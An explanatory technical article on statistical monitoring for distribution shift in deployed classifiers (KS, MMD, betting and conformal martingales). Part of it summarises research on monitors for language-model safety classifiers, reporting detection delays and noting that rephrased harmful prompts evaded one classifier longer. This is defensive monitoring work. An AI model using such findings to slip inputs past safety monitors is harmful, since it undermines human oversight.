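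Differences between datasets can have the opposite effect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* therefore takes its 655 OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. On EVA02, a large vision network, the best of 21 detectors, chosen separately for each dataset, reached an AUROC of 0.93 on SSB-hard and 0.96 on ImageNet-OOD, but only 0.84 on the new set.

A shop can avoid both faults by photographing, on its own scale, fruit that it doesn't sell. With two hundred such photographs, each showing a different piece and together covering many kinds of fruit, it could measure the detection rate to within about seven percentage points.

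## Testing again and again in operation

A test's false-alarm rate applies to a single decision, but a monitor runs the test repeatedly. Suppose a chain of 24-hour shops pools its checkout images and tests a batch of 50 every minute. At the 5% level, those 1,440 tests a day would raise an average of 72 false alarms.

At one test per minute, an operator who wants one false alarm in 30 days needs a significance level of 1/43,200, or about 0.000023. With one score per image, a batch of 50 images and a very large reference set, this raises the KS gap that triggers an alarm from about 0.19 to 0.34. Detecting a gap of 0.19 at the new level takes about 154 images. A permutation test would need at least 43,199 shuffles before its p-value could get that low.

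Adding new images to an inconclusive batch and testing again causes the same problem. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a drug trial that finds no effect in 100 participants and tests again with 200. If the second test includes the first 100 people, a useless drug has about an 8% chance of passing at least one of the two tests at the 5% level. With five equally spaced tests, the chance is 14%, and with no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is eventually certain.

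### Repeated frames and busy hours

A stricter level doesn't help if the images in a batch are near copies of each other. At 25 frames a second, 50 video frames cover two seconds and may all show the same lemon. If the classifier gives every frame the same confidence v, the KS gap is the larger of F(v) and 1 − F(v), where F is the cumulative distribution for normal images. The gap is therefore at least 0.5, so the monitor raises an alarm on every such batch, even at the 0.000023 level.

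Several images from one patient cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a batch contains ten images from each of five patients, and the scores of any two images from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The batch average then varies as much as the average of nine independent images, and a test of that average with a nominal 5% false alarm rate raises a false alarm about 40% of the time. Using one image per patient, or one per piece of fruit, removes this dependence but not slower influences, such as sunlight that affects every picture for an hour.

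The mix of classes also changes during the day. Suppose bananas make up 10% of sales overall but half of sales between seven and eight in the morning. With an accurate classifier, the gap in the banana output is 0.40 for that hour. KS tests on twenty softmax outputs at the strict level raise an alarm when the gap reaches 0.38, so the chain gets about 40 alarms every morning that are correct but unhelpful, like the one set off by new lamps.

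### Calibrating on whole sequences

To set the threshold, an operator can replay recordings of normal days in their original order, run the monitor as it would run in operation, and choose the value that produces false alarms as rarely as intended. Shuffling the images would break up the runs of repeated frames and the busy hours.

The drawback is that estimating a threshold's false alarm rate requires a long recording of normal operation. If a threshold produces three alarms in 90 normal days, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 10 days to one in 145 days.

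Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, calibrates a KS monitor on whole streams, though for classifiers that judge whether text prompts to a language model are harmful rather than for image classifiers. Leong runs the monitor on 50 normal streams, records the highest KS statistic in each and sets the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. As with Detectron, thresholds set from so few runs are imprecise, which may be why measured false-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across four classifiers.

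The choice of normal data mattered more. When Leong replaced the uniform test prompts with a harmless mixture that included conversations, computer code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. A shop that calibrates only on afternoon pictures could expect a similar rise in false alarms at breakfast time. Calibrating on pictures from the whole day fixes the false alarms but raises the threshold for every hour. Comparing each hour with reference pictures from the same hour should preserve more statistical power.

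If recordings are scarce, the operator can simulate sequences. Bhuniya, De and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sequential Monitoring of Image Streams Using Energy Statistics* for a fixed view, such as a satellite's view of a lake. Their monitor reduces each image to the outlines of the objects in it, so a smooth change in brightness has little effect. It then uses the energy distance to compare the latest outlines with a reference set. To simulate a sequence, they smooth the noise out of the reference images, then repeatedly pick one at random and add fresh noise. They run the complete monitor on these sequences and look for the alarm threshold that gives a chosen *average run length*, the average number of decisions before a false alarm.

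This simulation accounts for the overlap between successive batches, but it draws each image independently, so it doesn't reproduce slow changes such as passing clouds. The method also needs images that line up exactly, and images of fruit on a scale don't.

### MMD on a moving window

A monitor can test a window of the latest W images each time a new image arrives. Successive windows share all but one image, so their results are strongly correlated. If one test raises no alarm, the next probably won't either. A threshold that gives the first test a false-alarm probability of 1 in 5,000 therefore gives later tests a lower one, and the monitor becomes less sensitive than the operator intended.

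Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, correct for this with a series of thresholds:

1. Split the stored images at random into a reference set and a short simulated stream of 2W − 1 images.
2. Compute MMD² for each window in the stream, and repeat with many random splits.
3. Set the first threshold so that the desired share of streams, such as 1 in 5,000, exceeds it.
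4. Discard those streams, and set the next threshold from the ones that remain.
5. Continue for W thresholds, then keep using the last one.

Each test then has the same probability of a false alarm, given that no earlier test has raised one. On synthetic data, the average time to a false alarm was within about 1% of the target, while an earlier MMD method missed its target by 20% to 25%. During operation, each new image needs only about as many comparisons as there are reference images.

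They also tried the method on the Camelyon17 tissue images, using an autoencoder that reduced each image to 32 numbers. With a window of 100 images and a target of 5,000 images between false alarms, the measured average was 4,949. When the images switched to a new hospital, the alarm came after 52.8 images on average, by which point about half the window was from that hospital.

Detectron looks much faster because it usually needed only ten images to detect this kind of shift, but at the 5% level it raises false alarms 25 times as often.

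The simulated streams consist of randomly chosen images, so the 5,000 applies only if the real images are independent. A monitor with a fixed window can also miss weak shifts, because it discards older evidence. In *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), the method of Cobb and colleagues and another MMD detector both missed a drift of 0.3 in the mean of two-dimensional normal data. Their scores stayed level after the change, while the score of a method that accumulated evidence kept rising. That method had the advantage of being given both distributions.

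### Betting against the null hypothesis

A monitor can also accumulate evidence by tracking the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the distribution has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and must choose each bet before seeing the next image. The bets are fair if nothing has changed, so the expected wealth then never exceeds 1. The monitor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

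This keeps the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the monitor runs. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the average final wealth is at most 1 because the game is fair. If more than one run in twenty reached 20, the average would be above 1. The general result is called Ville's inequality.

For example, each round could compare one new photograph with one stored photograph. If nothing has changed, either is equally likely to have the lower classifier confidence. The gambler stakes half of the current wealth on the new one, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. After a camera change that lowers confidence, a run might look like this:

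| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | new | new | stored | new | new | new | new | new | new | new | new |
| Wealth | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |

The alarm comes at the eleventh pair. If the new photograph has the lower confidence 80% of the time, the average delay is about 16 pairs. At that rate, staking 95% each time would shrink the wealth towards zero, because one loss wipes out the gains from more than four wins. If the new photograph has the lower confidence only 55% of the time, the best stake is 10%, and the wealth takes about 600 pairs to reach 20.

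### Learning what to bet on

Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, turn MMD into such a game. They use the earlier pairs to estimate the witness function, which shows where the two distributions differ most. The wealth then changes by

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ · (gₜ(xₜ) − gₜ(yₜ)))

Here xₜ and yₜ are the two images in the pair, gₜ is the estimated witness function, scaled to lie between −½ and ½, and λₜ is the stake. Both gₜ and λₜ depend only on earlier pairs. The test needs no shuffling, and it uses every image first as test data and then as training data, so the operator doesn't have to split the batch.

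The guarantee also requires less independence than usual. The pairs must be independent of each other, but the two images in a pair need not be, as long as swapping them makes no statistical difference when nothing has changed. The monitor could therefore pair each new photograph with a stored one from the same hour of the day, so that the breakfast bananas would appear in both the new and stored images. But every round uses up a stored photograph, so at 50 images a minute, the chain would need 72,000 unused stored photographs a day.

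The stake affects how fast the wealth grows. A common strategy picks the stake that would have earned most in the past, but the early rounds relied on poor estimates of the witness function. To judge the current estimate instead, Xu and colleagues leave out one earlier pair at a time, estimate the witness function from the others and check how well it would have done on the omitted pair. With a safeguard against large early stakes, their strategy outperformed earlier ones on a variety of kernel tests. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) uses a classifier to supply the bets and multiplies the evidence from successive samples in the same way.

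Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid needing fresh stored images by subtracting the witness function's average over a fixed calibration set from its value on each new image. The gambler can keep learning from the incoming images but must not learn from the calibration set. In one version, a language model proposes written descriptions of the differences, which also give the operator a possible explanation for the alarm. On three real text and image datasets, monitors that kept learning detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

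The guarantee is now only approximate, because an error in the calibration average makes every round slightly unfair. Zhou and colleagues found that 30 calibration examples were enough to control false alarms in their experiments, but Leong's simulations with a simpler betting test suggest using more. At a nominal 5% level, the false-alarm rate over 500 steps was at most 0.8% when the test used the true average, 2.2% when it used an estimate from 2,000 scores, and 4.5% when it used an estimate from 500.

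### Restarting the game

A gambler who bets through a long normal period may have almost nothing left when the change comes. In the coin-like game, betting half the wealth each round, 50 wins and 50 losses reduce it to about 0.0000006 of its starting value. Recovering the loss after the camera change takes about 77 extra pairs. Learning to bet less while nothing happens slows the loss but doesn't remove the problem.

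An *e-detector* solves it by starting a new gambler, with a wealth of 1, at every step. The monitor can watch the largest wealth, as the change detector in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) does, or the total. The total is easy to update:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) · (the factor by which the wealth changes at step t)

This guarantee is weaker than the previous one because new gamblers keep starting to bet, so a false alarm will eventually occur. But the average number of images before a false alarm is at least as large as the threshold. At 50 images a minute, a threshold of 2,160,000 makes the average time to a false alarm at least 30 days.

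Wealth grows exponentially after a change, so it can reach even a threshold of 2,160,000 fairly quickly. If the new photograph has the lower confidence 80% of the time, a gambler who stakes half their wealth each time reaches that threshold after about 80 images, compared with 16 for a threshold of 20. The strict KS test on batches of 50 would detect this shift about as quickly.

The difference is much larger for a weak shift. If the new photograph has the lower confidence only 55% of the time, a betting monitor that knows the best stake in advance needs about 2,900 images, or an hour. A real monitor would be somewhat slower because it has to learn the stake. With the same rate of false alarms, and assuming bell-shaped scores, the KS test on batches of 50 would take at least 19 hours on average. Larger batches would shorten that delay, but the test would then take longer to detect a broken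 camera.

### Conformal test martingales

The gambler can also bet on conformal p-values, which rank each new image's score among those of normal images. *Martingale* is the mathematical name for the wealth in a fair game. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, the gambler bets on small p-values. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The factor never exceeds 1.5, so reaching 20 takes at least eight images. Their strategy divides the wealth between the three values of ε and keeps moving some of it, so it can respond to shifts in either direction.

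The exact guarantee requires the p-values to be independent when nothing has changed. They are independent if each image joins the calibration set after it is tested and the ranking breaks ties at random. But after a change, the calibration set gradually fills with new images, which then count as normal, and the evidence of a change stops growing. A fixed calibration set avoids this but makes the p-values dependent, as described earlier for single images.

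In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove that the delay of standard methods can grow with the square root of the average run length, while the delay of their new method grows only with its logarithm, the best possible rate. For an average run length of 2,160,000, the square root is about 1,470 and the logarithm about 15. These figures leave out constants and the size of the shift, so they are not delays in images, but they show how much a strict false-alarm target can lengthen the delay. Lowering the alarm threshold also shortens the delay, and *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) does this by calibrating the threshold on normal data.

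*WATCH* also includes a weighted martingale meant to ignore mild changes. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current inputs and raises an alarm only if the new examples still look unusual. Prinster and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 images with artificially altered brightness. When more than half the images were clean and the rest had the mildest change, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. The weighted martingale also stayed below its threshold at a medium level, with 40% of the images clean, but raised an alarm at the strongest level, with 30% clean.

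Their main martingales need the correct label for each example, which a checkout monitor doesn't have. A secondary one uses only the inputs but, like any other two-sample test, it also responds to harmless changes. The weights can also fail. They come from a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones, and Leong found that with large embeddings this classifier could separate the two perfectly. Every calibration example then got the minimum weight, so the adjustment stopped working without any warning. This happened with three of the four text classifiers. Reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers with PCA largely fixed the problem for the two classifiers on which Leong tested it under a real shift.

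### Windows against accumulated evidence

Leong also compared KS, MMD and betting monitors on streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, mostly harmful. This is a large change, so the detection delays are a poor guide to subtle shifts in photographs. With a moving window of 100 scores, the KS monitor raised the alarm an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. Across 800 streams with windows of 100 or 200, it never missed the change entirely. But 13% of cases counted as failures because it raised the alarm too early or also raised one on a matching stream without a change.

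The average detection delay ranged from 23.5 to 93.9 prompts, depending on the classifier and shift. Rephrased harmful prompts were quick to detect with one classifier and slow with another. Sun and Lampert found a similar difference between classifiers for camera faults.

When both tests used the same 500 reference scores, KS needed 27.5 prompts on average to detect the change and the betting test needed 35.7. The betting test had seemed better at first, when KS used only 100 reference scores. MMD on the embeddings detected the change in all 120 streams at the first test, which came after 100 new prompts because Leong tested only full windows.

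These abrupt, complete changes favour a short window. Leong also simulated streams in which only some of the scores changed, and compared KS with CUSUM, a running total of deviations that resets to zero whenever it would become negative. KS with a window of 100 detected the shift in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of the scores had changed. CUSUM did so when 4% had changed, after about 930 steps. On harmless mixed traffic, however, CUSUM's false-alarm rate was close to 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results. A method that accumulates weak evidence also accumulates small errors in its estimate of normal scores, so an operator should test it on recorded days before relying on it.
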